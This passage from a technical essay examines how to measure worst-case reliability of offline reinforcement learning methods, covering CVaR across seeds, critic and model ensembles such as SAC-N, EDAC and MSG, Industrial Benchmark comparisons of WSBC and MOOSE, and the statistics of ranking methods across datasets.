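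One study generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each with every algorithm, and computed each policy's performance. It reported the mean and the 1%-CVaR, the average of the worst 1,000 runs. If scores are normally distributed, the standard error of that CVaR estimate is about 0.015 standard deviations. The tenth percentile estimated from five runs has a typical error of 0.68 standard deviations, even though it is a less extreme quantity.

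The first test was a small grid with 25 squares and four actions, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. One competing algorithm, RaMDP, subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions. Its mean score was among the best, but its 1%-CVaR showed catastrophic runs on small datasets. One version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. A failure that affects 1% of runs would appear in only 5% of five-run experiments, so a normal offline comparison would very probably have missed this difference.

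A learner without safeguards also improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often learned catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome in those examples made a bad action look good.

These tails come from a different source of variation than those in a five-seed table. Laroche and colleagues drew a new dataset for every run, so their CVaR includes the risk of a misleading dataset. The Industrial Benchmark percentiles hold each dataset fixed and reflect only the variation from training and from when it stopped. For an engineer who already has a dataset, that variation is the relevant risk. An engineer choosing a method before the data is collected faces both risks.

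*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) went further and reported the 0.1%-CVaR, for which 1,000 runs give only one observation. In one of its experiments, each run also had a new random task and a new baseline, so scores had to be normalised for comparison, and the tail could include unusually difficult tasks as well as unlucky data.

Experiments with neural networks use fewer runs. Laroche and colleagues tested a neural version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter with 300 runs and reported the 10%-CVaR, the average of the worst 30. The version without safeguards was significantly worse than the baseline on average, and its 10%-CVaR was the lowest possible score. SPIBB's mean was significantly better than the baseline's from a threshold of 1, but its 10%-CVaR was better only from a threshold of 8. Someone tuning the threshold on mean performance could therefore have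 chosen a value at which the worst runs were, on average, no better than the baseline's.

The baseline in that experiment was a single fixed policy, so it had no bad runs, but its CVaR curve was still separate from its mean curve. Laroche and colleagues explain that this happened because their evaluations were not exact. Selecting the worst 10% of measured scores also selects tests that scored low by chance, so the baseline's own CVaR is a fairer reference for the trained policies' CVaR than its mean.

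### Thirty runs, or five runs on sixty games

Even 300 runs are too many for most deep reinforcement learning studies. Chan and colleagues used 30 runs for each of five online algorithms on simulated robots, so the worst tenth consisted of three runs. To get a confidence interval for a measure of variation across runs, they resampled whole runs and recalculated the measure each time. Unlike the 1.7 formula, this method treats each run as the independent unit. With 30 runs, there is a 96% chance that at least one falls below the true tenth percentile.

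During training, SAC and TD3 had the best median scores, which were about equal, but SAC was more reliable by every measure. When Chan and colleagues tested the final policies over repeated rollouts, both were unreliable compared with the other algorithms. Comparing medians would not have shown these differences in reliability.

Chan and colleagues also analysed four algorithms on 60 Atari games, with only five runs per game. With so few runs, the 10% CVaR across runs on any one game can use just the worst run. To deal with this, they ranked the algorithms within each game and averaged the ranks over all 60, so an unlucky run in one game has little influence on the overall result. Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, another variant of the same game-playing algorithm, but IQN ranked higher on many of the reliability measures.

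Averaging ranks makes five runs per game more useful, but a rank does not show whether the worst run was slightly below the rest or a complete failure. The average also covers 60 games, whereas an engineer usually has one plant. Chan and colleagues found that the order of the algorithms was often fairly consistent across environments, but not always. SAC's runs varied no more than the other algorithms' on most of the robot tasks, but slightly more on HalfCheetah. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring reliability on the environment of interest where possible.

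## Do ensembles make the worst runs better?

Many offline methods use ensembles, which are meant to make bad runs less common. An algorithm usually averages the members' outputs or takes the lowest, and these two choices affect the chance of a bad run differently.

### Averages and minimums

Suppose K networks estimate the same quantity, each estimate has a variance of σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average combines K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

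variance of the average = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²]/K² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.4, the average has an SD of 7.4 with four members, 6.8 with ten and 6.4 with 64. The SD stays above 6.3 however many members are added.

The correlation stays above zero because all the members learn from the same dataset. If a rare action happened to turn out well in the data, every member will overestimate its value. This shared error doesn't show up in a table of five seeds, because it shifts all the runs together. In the example, the shared error has an SD of 6.3 and each member's own error has an SD of 7.7. Averaging 64 members cuts the SD of the members' own error to 1.0, so estimates from different seeds would agree to within about a point while all being wrong by around 6.

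Taking the minimum instead is deliberately pessimistic. With independent, normally distributed estimates, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 SDs below the mean, the lowest of four 1.03, the lowest of ten 1.54 and the lowest of 500 about 3.04. Going from ten members to 500 only about doubles this gap. A positive correlation ρ between the estimates shrinks the gap, multiplying it by √(1 − ρ).

An invented case shows how this can prevent failures. In some state, the recorded action is worth 50, and every network knows it. A bad action that the data do not cover is worth 20, but the networks' estimates of it have a mean of 45 and an SD of 10. A good untried action is worth 60, and its estimates have a mean of 60 and the same SD. The policy prefers an untried action to the recorded one if the lowest estimate for it is above 50:

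| Members | Prefers the bad action (independent estimates) | Prefers the bad action (correlation 0.5) | Prefers the good action (independent estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 84% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 71% |
| 4 | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 10 | below 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

Larger ensembles avoid the bad action more reliably, but they also miss the good one more often. An ensemble can therefore make failures rarer while lowering the mean score.

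### Ensembles of transition models

MOOSE trains four models of how the environment responds. To judge a policy, it simulates 100 steps in each model and adds up the discounted rewards, which gives four estimated returns, R₁ to R₄. Swazinna and colleagues blend the lowest with the mean:

estimated return = η × min(R₁, …, R₄) + (1 − η) × mean(R₁, …, R₄), with η = 0.5.

If the estimates are independent and normal, the blend is 0.51 SDs below the mean, which is slightly less cautious than the minimum of two. MOOSE also penalises states and actions unlike those in the data. It detects them with a network trained to compress and reconstruct the recorded states and actions. The training objective gives this penalty a weight of 0.99 and the estimated return 0.01, so the penalty may well account for more of MOOSE's caution than the ensemble does.

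WSBC also uses four models, but Swazinna and colleagues take the lowest predicted reward at every step. If one model predicts rewards of −1 and then −3, and another predicts −3 and then −1, both predict a total of −4, but WSBC adds the two −3s and estimates −6. At the discount factor of 0.97 that both papers use, WSBC's deduction over 100 steps would be nearly eight times that from taking the lowest total across whole simulations, if the models' errors were independent from step to step. The two deductions would be equal if the same model were the lowest at every step.

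Neither paper compares an ensemble of four models with a single model. MOOSE had better tenth percentiles than BRAC, BCQ and a similar method called BEAR on most datasets, but those algorithms use value functions rather than transition models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ensemble contributed. WSBC's score of −243 on one dataset suggests that taking the minimum over four models does not always prevent a collapse. All four models learn from the same data, so they can all be wrong about the same region.

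### Ensembles of value functions

Researchers often call a value network a critic. Like TD3, SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. An, Moon and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, simply raised the number to N and called the result SAC-N. Leaving out a bonus that SAC gives for random behaviour, all N critics learn to match one shared target,

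y = r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′)),

and the policy learns to maximise the minimum of Q₁(s, π(s)) to Q_N(s, π(s)).

An and colleagues checked that taking the minimum across critics penalises random actions more than recorded ones. With ten critics on HalfCheetah-medium, the gap between the critics' mean and minimum was much larger for random actions throughout training, and the difference between the two kinds of action grew with the number of critics. But some Hopper datasets required 200 to 500 critics.

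They traced this to critics that agree too much near the data. Suppose three critics give a recorded action the same value, and their estimates all rise by 5 points per unit in one direction away from it. One unit away, all three estimates are 5 points higher, so their minimum is too. If the slopes are 5, 0 and −5 instead, the minimum falls by 5. For a small step of length k, the variance among the critics is about k² times the variance of their slopes in that direction.

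Their second algorithm, EDAC, therefore adds a diversity term to the critics' training loss. The term penalises high cosine similarity between the slopes of each pair of critics at the recorded actions. This similarity is 1 when the slopes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics on Hopper. It averaged 85.2 over 18 walking-robot datasets, against 84.5 for SAC-N.

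Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, object to the shared target. In their algorithm, MSG, each critic learns from its own next estimate:

yᵢ = r + γ × Qᵢ(s′, a′).

In MSG, only the policy is pessimistic. It maximises a lower confidence bound, the critics' mean minus b times their SD, where b is usually 4 or 8. Even the minimum of 500 critics is only about 3 SDs below the mean, so MSG can be more cautious than SAC-N with far fewer critics. Extra critics also serve a different purpose than in SAC-N, as they make the SD estimate more accurate without increasing the average deduction. The estimated SD is typically off by about 40% with four independent critics and by about 9% with 64.

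Ghasemipour and colleagues base their objection on an analysis of very wide networks, in which shared pessimistic targets can make estimates too optimistic. Suppose the critics' own errors about an action have an SD of 1, their errors about the next step have an SD of 3, and the next-step errors enter the first estimate with a weight of −0.5. (Weights can be negative because fitting a network at one point may lower its output at another.) Shared targets take the SDs first and then combine them, for a deduction of 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, which is a bonus. Independent targets combine the errors first and then take the SD, for a deduction of √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8, which can't turn into a bonus because an SD can't be negative. In 221 of the 1,000 simulations they ran with linear models, shared targets gave a bonus to at least one action.

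The practical evidence on shared targets is mixed. On D4RL's AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal, both shared-target versions tested failed completely. On the walking robots, a shared minimum over four critics matched MSG, but with 64 critics its performance dropped significantly in seven of 12 settings. Yet SAC-N got its best Hopper results with a shared minimum over hundreds of critics.

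### Averaging the actions of separate policies

SAC-N, EDAC, MSG, MOOSE and WSBC all output one policy per run. A practitioner who trains several runs and can't tell which is best could instead deploy all of them together and average their actions:

π̄(s) = [π₁(s) + … + π_K(s)]/K.

Suppose the best valve setting in some state is 50, and the loss is the squared distance from it. Five policies choose 44, 47, 51, 55 and 58, for an average loss of 27. Their average action is 51, which has a loss of 1. If a sixth of the variance in the policies' errors came from the shared dataset, then ρ = 1/6 in the formula above, and averaging five policies would cut the variance of the action to a third of a single policy's.

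Averaging also replaces the risk of a large loss from a failed run with a smaller, certain loss. If four policies choose 50 and one always chooses 0, deploying one at random risks a loss of 2,500 one time in five, while the average action of 40 always gives a loss of 100. The median action would still be 50. With a 20% failure rate, three or more of five policies fail only 6% of the time, so the median would usually be safe. It would not help on a dataset where nearly every run fails, as MOReL's seem to have done on the Industrial Benchmark.

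The method depends on the average of two good actions also being good. If one policy steers left round an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their actions would send the vehicle straight into it.

### Ensemble members are not extra seeds

Taking the minimum over critics protects against the worst critic within a run, whereas the tenth percentile over seeds describes the worst runs. Five runs with 64 critics each involve 320 value networks but only five policies, so they provide five observations of the algorithm. The critics within a run train one policy together, so their disagreement can't be used to estimate the spread between separately trained policies. They disagree about the value of an action, while the seed SD measures how much the final scores differ. A run can get a very low score even when its critics agree closely, if they all make the same mistake.

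A policy that averages five runs counts as a single observation, so testing five such policies independently takes 25 training runs. Reusing the same five runs in different combinations would require less training, but the resulting policies would share members, and the spread among them would be smaller than among independent policies.

### A lower mean with a better tenth percentile

Suppose an ensemble method, A, has a true mean of 80 and a seed SD of 4, while a simpler method, B, has a mean of 84 and an SD of 10. If scores are normal, A's tenth percentile is 80 − 1.28 × 4 = 74.9 and B's is 84 − 1.28 × 10 = 71.2. A is therefore the safer choice for someone who will deploy one run, even though B is better on average. Each point an ensemble takes off the SD raises the tenth percentile by 1.28 points if the mean stays the same. Here A's SD is 6 points lower, which raises its tenth percentile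 by 7.7 points, while its lower mean reduces it by 4.

Five runs of each method can't establish a difference in worst-case percentiles. The standard error of a percentile estimated from five runs is 0.76 times the method's standard deviation, or 3.1 points for A and 7.6 for B, so the difference of 3.7 points has a standard error of about 8. Small-sample bias also raises B's estimate more than A's, because B's scores vary more. With the usual interpolation, A's average lead shrinks to 1.4 points, and B comes out ahead in roughly 40% of five-run comparisons. Detecting the difference in percentiles with 80% power would take about 200 runs of each method.

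Showing that A varies less is easier, but with five runs each, an F-test on the variances still needs a ratio of 3.1 between the observed SDs. With the true ratio of 2.5, the test would detect the difference only 34% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 12 runs of each method. Halving the SD would still be a useful improvement, but detecting it with the same power would take about 18 runs each. The test also assumes normal scores, and a single failed run can decide its result.

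A smaller spread doesn't prove that the worst runs are better, though, as four rows from the results of An and colleagues make clear. They used four seeds, and the ± is presumably an SD:

| Dataset | SAC, 2 critics | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 55.2 ± 27.8 | 67.5 ± 1.2 | 65.9 ± 0.6 |
| Hopper-medium | 0.8 ± 0.0 | 100.3 ± 0.3 | 101.6 ± 0.6 |
| Hopper-random | 9.9 ± 1.5 | 31.3 ± 0.0 | 25.3 ± 10.4 |
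| Robot hand turning a pen, human data | 4.3 ± 3.8 | 9.5 ± 1.1 | 52.1 ± 8.6 |

With four seeds, the ratio has to exceed 3.9. On HalfCheetah-medium it is 23, so the larger ensemble clearly reduced the spread. On Hopper-medium, plain SAC had almost no spread because every run failed, and SAC-N greatly improved the worst runs while slightly increasing the SD. On the pen task, SAC-N varied less than EDAC but scored far lower, and simple imitation scored 25.8. An and colleagues suggest that the small dataset, only 5,000 transitions, may be partly responsible.

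EDAC's result on Hopper-random is consistent with three runs scoring near 30 and one near 10. EDAC matches SAC-N's average over all the datasets with many fewer critics, but it seems to have been less reliable on Hopper-random.

### Did more critics reduce the spread between seeds?

The best evidence comes from Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy produces actions by gradually removing noise, and it uses independent targets and a lower confidence bound of 4 SDs, much like MSG. They varied the number of critics on four AntMaze tasks, with five seeds each:

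| Critics | Medium-play | Medium-diverse | Large-play | Large-diverse | Typical SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 ± 26.4 | 67.2 ± 7.6 | 48.2 ± 10.8 | 58.8 ± 11.4 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 84.0 ± 5.0 | 71.8 ± 14.1 | 54.2 ± 10.0 | 43.2 ± 16.1 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 87.2 ± 1.1 | 87.2 ± 3.8 | 52.4 ± 13.0 | 69.0 ± 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 83.6 ± 7.7 | 88.0 ± 2.2 | 71.8 ± 5.8 | 76.4 ± 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 64 | 91.4 ± 1.5 | 91.6 ± 2.3 | 81.2 ± 3.0 | 76.4 ± 2.1 | 2.3 |

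The last column is the square root of the average variance across the four tasks. The standard deviation fell by a factor of 17.6 on medium-play and by 3.3 to 5.4 on the other three tasks when the number of critics rose from one to 64. All four ratios exceed 3.1, which is strong evidence for an ablation with only five seeds.

The steps in between are less clear. On medium-play, the SD rose from 1.1 with four critics to 7.7 with 16. The 1.1 was probably due to luck. Each run had 100 test episodes, and at a success rate of 87%, chance alone would give the five scores an SD of 3.3, even if the policies were equally good. The typical SD falls steadily because pooling four tasks evens out such luck.

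The figures for 64 critics are also slightly smaller than test noise alone would produce. One possible reason is the choice of checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the policy in the simulator during training and appear to have used the results to select models, which would hide some collapses late in training. An offline practitioner can't select models this way and could see a larger spread.

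The results of Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest a weaker effect on the spread. They compared four critics with 64 on six AntMaze tasks and three simpler mazes, using the best settings they found for each number. If the ± is an SD over five runs, the spread fell by more than a factor of 3.1 on only one of the nine tasks, and there the factor was 3.2. Even so, some of their results are good evidence of better worst runs, because the mean rose so much. The gains below assume normal scores:

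| Method and AntMaze task | Fewer critics | 64 critics | Ratio of SDs | Gain in tenth percentile (SE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, medium-play, from 1 | 50.2 ± 26.4 | 91.4 ± 1.5 | 17.6 | 73 (17) |
| Diffusion policy, large-play, from 4 | 52.4 ± 13.0 | 81.2 ± 3.0 | 4.3 | 42 (8) |
| Diffusion policy, large-diverse, from 16 | 76.4 ± 8.5 | 76.4 ± 2.1 | 4.0 | 8 (6) |
| MSG, large-play, from 4 | 46.8 ± 14.7 | 72.6 ± 7.0 | 2.1 | 36 (10) |
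| MSG, large-diverse, from 4 | 58.2 ± 9.6 | 71.4 ± 12.2 | 0.8 | 10 (10) |

For MSG on large-play, the change in spread is too small to establish, but the tenth percentile rose by more than three standard errors, with most of the gain coming from a 26-point rise in the mean. For the diffusion policy on large-diverse, the mean didn't change between 16 critics and 64, and the SD fell by a factor of four, but the tenth percentile rose by only about 1.5 standard errors.

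Ghasemipour and colleagues found no noticeable difference in performance between four critics and 64 on the walking robots. They think larger ensembles help most when the data are diverse.

### Small ensembles with imitation

In *Balancing policy constraint and ensemble size in uncertainty-based offline reinforcement learning*, Beeson and Montana (2023) aimed for similar performance with ten critics by adding an imitation term, like the one in TD3+BC, to the policy's objective. A policy that stays near the data gives the critics less training on distant actions, so they disagree more about those actions, and a small ensemble produces a large enough deduction. Two versions of the method roughly matched SAC-N and EDAC on the walking robots, and one slightly exceeded MSG's AntMaze average. Beeson and Montana also used the same settings for every dataset from a given robot, while the SAC-N, EDAC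 and MSG results relied on tuning for each dataset, which a practitioner could not do without a simulator.

The reported ± is one standard error over all the test episodes of five runs pooled together, so it can't show whether the runs became more alike. On AntMaze large-play the better version scored 76.2 ± 1.9, and 500 independent attempts with a 76.2% chance of success have a standard error of √(0.762 × 0.238/500) = 1.9%. The figure would be the same if every run succeeded 76.2% of the time or if four runs succeeded 95% of the time and the fifth almost never.

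Beeson and Montana's plot of the worst episodes is more informative. For each walking-robot dataset, it compares the mean of 50 test episodes, ten from each run, with the worst one. The difference was negligible in most cases, and only one dataset gave clearly unreliable policies. If each run had a one-in-five chance of failing, we would expect about eight of the 12 datasets to show a collapse. The plot is therefore good evidence that the method is reliable on these robots, but there is no equivalent plot for a single critic, so it can't show how much of that reliability is due to the ensemble. When Beeson and Montana removed either the ensemble or the imitation term, mean scores fell overall, and removing the imitation term caused catastrophic failures on some tasks.

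### Newer results

*SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (Zheng, 2025) adds a critic ensemble and EDAC's diversity term to TD7, a successor of TD3. Zheng reports greater stability based on the learning curves, but the spread across three seeds does not consistently support this. The ensemble version had the larger SD on five of the six HalfCheetah datasets. On HalfCheetah-medium-expert it scored 93.9 ± 35.2, against 106.9 ± 0.9 for TD7, which could reflect two runs near 114 and one near 53. On Hopper-medium-replay the ensemble version had the higher mean and smaller SD, scoring 101.1 ± 0.6 against 76.7 ± 22.9 for TD7.

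Both ratios of SDs are close to 40, and with three seeds any ratio above 6.2 is significant. But the ensemble's runs varied much more than the other algorithm's on one dataset and much less on the other. A simpler explanation than an effect of the ensemble is that each algorithm had at least one bad run somewhere, and three seeds are too few to tell how often that happens.

In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) subtract a further α standard deviations (SDs) from the critics' minimum when they calculate the shared target. With two critics, the minimum is already one SD below the mean (using the SD that divides by the number of critics), so the total deduction is 1 + α SDs. The policy maximizes the critics' average, so it is less conservative than in SAC-N.

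Over five seeds, the method's reported returns are higher and vary less, both online and when it is added to TD3+BC. But each reported score is the run's best during training, so a run that reached 90 and then collapsed to 10 would count as 90. These scores therefore can't show whether the method reduces the risk of deploying a bad final policy.

### Excess pessimism and cost

Using many critics together with strong imitation can make a policy too cautious. Beeson and Montana varied both on Hopper-medium-expert. A weak imitation term needed a large ensemble to prevent overestimation, but with a large ensemble and a strong imitation term, the deduction from the value estimates became so large that the policy mostly copied the data, and scores fell. With larger ensembles, this happened at weaker levels of imitation. Zheng also found that 20 critics were not always better than ten.

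Pessimistic ensembles may also need long training. An and colleagues recommended 3 million updates for EDAC and reported scores of 106.8 on HalfCheetah-expert and 101.0 on Hopper-medium-replay. When Zheng reran it for 1 million updates, in a newer version of the simulator, it scored 3.4 and 33.7. Stopping early to save time could lower the score by far more than a larger ensemble would raise it.

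The time and memory needed for extra critics vary a great deal, because a graphics processor can train many small networks at once. In the tests by An and colleagues, 500 critics took about twice as long as two and used four times as much memory. For the diffusion policy of Zhang and colleagues, going from two critics to 64 added only 16% to the training time, since generating actions was the slow part. In both cases, the added time would have been enough for only a few extra seeds, and more runs of plain SAC on Hopper-medium would only have measured more precisely how badly it fails there.

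The choice is harder for MSG. Training with 64 separate critics ran at 11% of the speed of a single critic, while training with four ran at 64%. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried faster ensembles whose members share most of their weights. One with 64 members ran at 88% of the single-critic speed, but the weight-sharing ensembles failed on AntMaze with most settings, perhaps because members that share weights also share errors.

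At those speeds, five runs with 64 critics take as long as 29 runs with four. On the large mazes, the bigger ensemble is probably worth the extra time because it raises the mean so much. On the walking robots, where performance hardly changed, the 29 runs would be a better use of the time because they would very probably include a result from the worst tenth.

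## What follows when a method leads on some datasets only?

In the 2022 Industrial Benchmark table, WSBC has a better tenth percentile than MOOSE on 14 of the 16 datasets, but the size of its lead varies enormously. The table below gives WSBC's lead in points of return, with negative numbers where MOOSE is ahead:

| Behaviour policy | No random actions | 20% random | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
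| Bad | 177 | 10 | 7 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Mediocre | 12.2 | 8.1 | 6.1 | −171.9 | 6.8 |
| Optimized | −0.42 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 2.65 | 1.03 |

WSBC also leads by 0.35 points on the dataset in which every action is random.

The 16 leads add up to 72.3 points, so WSBC is ahead by 4.5 points on average. But bad-0.0 alone contributes 177 points. Without it, the sum is −104.7 and MOOSE is ahead by 7.0 points on average. Leaving out mediocre-0.6 instead raises WSBC's average lead to 16.3 points. WSBC's −243 on that dataset may come from a single failed run.

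Bad-0.0 is a strange dataset on which to decide between the methods. Swazinna and colleagues point out that its behaviour policy is much worse than a random one and never explores, so almost any other policy is an improvement. Staying close to the data, usually a sensible precaution, is therefore harmful here. MOOSE, BCQ and BEAR, which all stay near the recorded actions, scored −311, −313 and −322, while WSBC scored −134.

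The 2022 paper names two exceptions to the general lead of WSBC and MOOSE over the other seven methods: MOPO on bad-0.0 and CQL on optimized-0.8. (MOPO trains partly on data from a learned model and subtracts a penalty where the model is uncertain.) The table shows a third exception on bad-0.2, where MOPO scored −110.3 (standard error 4.3) and WSBC scored −118 (standard error 1). MOPO's lead is 1.7 times its standard error on bad-0.2 and 1.9 times on bad-0.0, so the evidence for these two exceptions is about equally strong, and neither is strong.

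### Different summaries of one table

Researchers have several ways to reduce a table of M datasets to one number per method. Let xₘ be a method's score on dataset m and yₘ a rival's:

| Summary | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (x₁ + … + x_M)/M | average score, with every dataset counting equally |
| Median | middle score | score on a typical dataset |
| Win count | number of datasets with xₘ > yₘ | how often the method is ahead, by any margin |
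| Average rank | mean of its places on the M datasets | usual position among the methods in the table |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | mean after dropping the lowest and highest quarters | typical score, ignoring the best and worst results |
| Optimality gap | mean of max(γ − x, 0) | average shortfall from a target γ, with no credit for exceeding it |
| Probability of improvement | mean over datasets of P(Xₘ > Yₘ) | chance that one run beats a rival's run on a random dataset |

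Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the last three. They calculate the IQM from individual runs pooled across all datasets. The Industrial Benchmark table has only one number per dataset, so the figures below use those numbers. The optimality gap assumes an operator who is satisfied with any return above −100.

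| Summary | WSBC | MOOSE | WSBC without bad-0.0 | MOOSE without bad-0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −86.6 | −91.2 | −83.5 | −76.5 |
| Median | −68.7 | −71.2 | −68.5 | −71.1 |
| IQM | −69.0 | −71.7 | −68.0 | −70.7 |
| Win count | 14 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Average rank among nine methods | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1.73 | 2.33 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 12.4 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 2.5 |

Removing bad-0.0 changes which method leads on the mean and the optimality gap, because both depend heavily on a few very low scores. WSBC leads on the other four summaries with or without bad-0.0. An engineer who expects data like most of these datasets would choose WSBC. One who mainly wants to avoid a score as low as −243 has some reason to prefer MOOSE, unless the data come from a controller as bad as the one that produced bad-0.0.

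The IQM is a poor guide to the risk of failed runs. If a fifth of all runs fail and score 0 while the rest score 80, the mean is 64 but the IQM is still 80, because all the failures are in the bottom quarter, which it drops. The IQM is stable with few runs, which is why Agarwal and colleagues prefer it to the median, but it can hide the failures that a tenth percentile is meant to show, whereas the optimality gap counts them in full.

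Estimating the probability of improvement requires the scores of individual runs. On one dataset, the estimate is the share of pairs, with one run from each method, in which the method scores higher, such as 21 of 25 for algorithms A and B in the earlier example. A count of datasets won can't replace it, because that count depends on the number of runs. If a method is half an SD better than its rival on every dataset, one of its runs beats one of the rival's 64% of the time, but its five-run mean is higher on about 79% of datasets. With unlimited runs, it would win on all of them. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with ten runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that several published improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the earlier method.

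Every summary also depends on which datasets are in the table and how much each one counts. *BenchScope* (2026) shows how easily first place can change on a leaderboard that ranks language models on six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were almost redundant, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing one of them left the overall order nearly unchanged, but the leader fell to fourth. When the researchers drew the six weights at random 10,000 times, a different model came first in 38% of the draws. The Industrial Benchmark table gives each behaviour policy about a third of the weight, and an operator whose plant has a reasonably good controller has no reason to give the bad policy that much.

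Average rank has a further weakness, because it depends on which other methods are present. A common procedure first applies the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would allow, and then compares pairs of methods with the Nemenyi test. For k methods on N datasets, two average ranks must differ by at least

q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where q is 3.10 for nine methods and 1.96 for two. With nine methods and 16 datasets, the required difference is 3.0. WSBC beats TD3+BC on 15 of the 16 datasets, yet their average ranks differ by only 2.9, so the result is not significant. If the table contained only these two methods, their ranks would differ by 0.88 and the test would require only 0.49. None of their scores has changed. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) found the same problem with seven classifiers on 54 datasets, where the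 verdict on one pair depended on which others were included. A direct test of the two methods avoids it.

### Noise, interaction or tuning?

A method may lead on only some datasets for three possible reasons, and which one applies affects the choice of method. The leads may be noise, in which case new seeds would produce a different pattern. The difference between the methods may really depend on the dataset, which is called an interaction. Or one method's settings may happen to suit some datasets better than others, in which case more tuning would change the pattern.

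In the Industrial Benchmark table, noise, interaction and tuning are all plausible explanations. WSBC's collapse on mediocre-0.6 could be noise. Its lead on bad-0.0 looks like an interaction between method and dataset, since there is a good reason for a method that stays near the recorded actions to fail there. Tuning could affect every result in the table. WSBC has a setting, d, that limits how far the policy's weights may move. In 2021, Swazinna and colleagues repeated their experiments with other values of d and acknowledged that performance depends on it. They did not explain how they chose the value used in the main table, and an engineer without a simulator would have to choose d without testing it first.

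An interaction between method and dataset can change the size of a lead or its direction. If A is 10 points better on one dataset and 2 points better on another, A is the right choice for both. The choice of method depends on the data only when the lead changes direction, which is called a crossover. On the bad and mediocre datasets, WSBC's lead tends to shrink as the share of random actions grows, apart from the collapse, so the interaction mostly affects the size of the lead. Part of the reason may be that both methods approach the best achievable return when the data cover more actions, which leaves less room for a difference.

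### How to test for an interaction

With two algorithms, the lead measured on dataset d is

lead = overall lead + interaction for dataset d + noise.

Showing that a method's lead depends on the dataset requires a test that compares the leads with one another. A common mistake is to test each dataset separately and conclude that the method works on the datasets where p is below 0.05 but not on the rest. Suppose that scores have an SD of 5 points across runs and each algorithm has five runs per dataset, so each lead has a standard error of 3.16. Algorithm A leads algorithm B by 8 points on the first dataset (p = 0.035) and by 3 on the second (p = 0.37). The difference between the two leads is 5 points, with a standard error of 4.47 (p = 0.28), so there is no good evidence that A's lead differs between the datasets.

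For more than two datasets, a standard statistic is

Q = Σ (lead_d − average lead)² / SE_d²,

where datasets with smaller standard errors count for more in the average. If the true lead is the same everywhere, Q averages one less than the number of datasets. With 16 datasets it should be about 15, and a value above 25 is significant at the 5% level. With five runs each, the standard errors are themselves so uncertain that Q averages about 20 even when there is no interaction. Pooling the SDs over all the datasets mostly solves this, provided that runs vary by similar amounts on each.

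The published standard errors for WSBC and MOOSE would give a very large Q, and nearly all of it would come from the mediocre-0.6 and bad-0.0 datasets. But those standard errors are probably far too small, so a proper test would need the individual run scores.

An interaction, meaning a lead that differs between datasets, is harder to detect than an overall lead. The difference between two leads has a variance of 4σ²/n, twice that of a single lead. Detecting a one-SD difference between two leads with 80% power takes about 32 runs of each method on each dataset, compared with 17 for a one-SD lead on a single dataset. Five seeds are enough to establish only very large interactions.

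Even a significant result may reflect tuning rather than a true interaction between method and dataset. Suppose two methods are equally good when well tuned, but one team developed its method on walking robots and kept the same settings for mazes. That method will lead on the robots and trail in the mazes, and adding seeds will only make the pattern more significant. Searching the settings of both methods equally thoroughly on every dataset would show whether the pattern remains.

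### Many tests, many false leads

Testing each dataset separately also produces false leads. If two methods are equally good on all 16 datasets, the chance of at least one falsely significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%.

Counting first places is riskier still, since every dataset has a winner even when the methods are equally good. With five equally good methods and 16 datasets, each method is expected to come first on about three, and any given method has a 40% chance of coming first on four or more. A paper could therefore truthfully report that a method had the best result on four datasets even though it has no advantage on any of them. Readers could probably find something those four datasets have in common, but an explanation found after seeing the results needs to be tested with new runs, preferably on new datasets.

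The Holm correction limits the chance of any false positive among several tests. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. P-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 all pass, because their thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Comparing every p-value with 0.05/3 would accept only the first. *An Empirical Evaluation of Similarity Measures for Time Series Classification* (2014) used Holm's method for this reason when comparing measures over 45 datasets.

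With 16 datasets, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0031 to be significant. An exact rank test on five runs per method can never reach that threshold, since its smallest possible p-value is 0.008. A t-test can, but only if the observed lead exceeds about 2.6 estimated SDs, compared with 1.46 for a single test. Five seeds can therefore rarely support a claim about one dataset picked from a long table.

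### Sixteen datasets from one simulator

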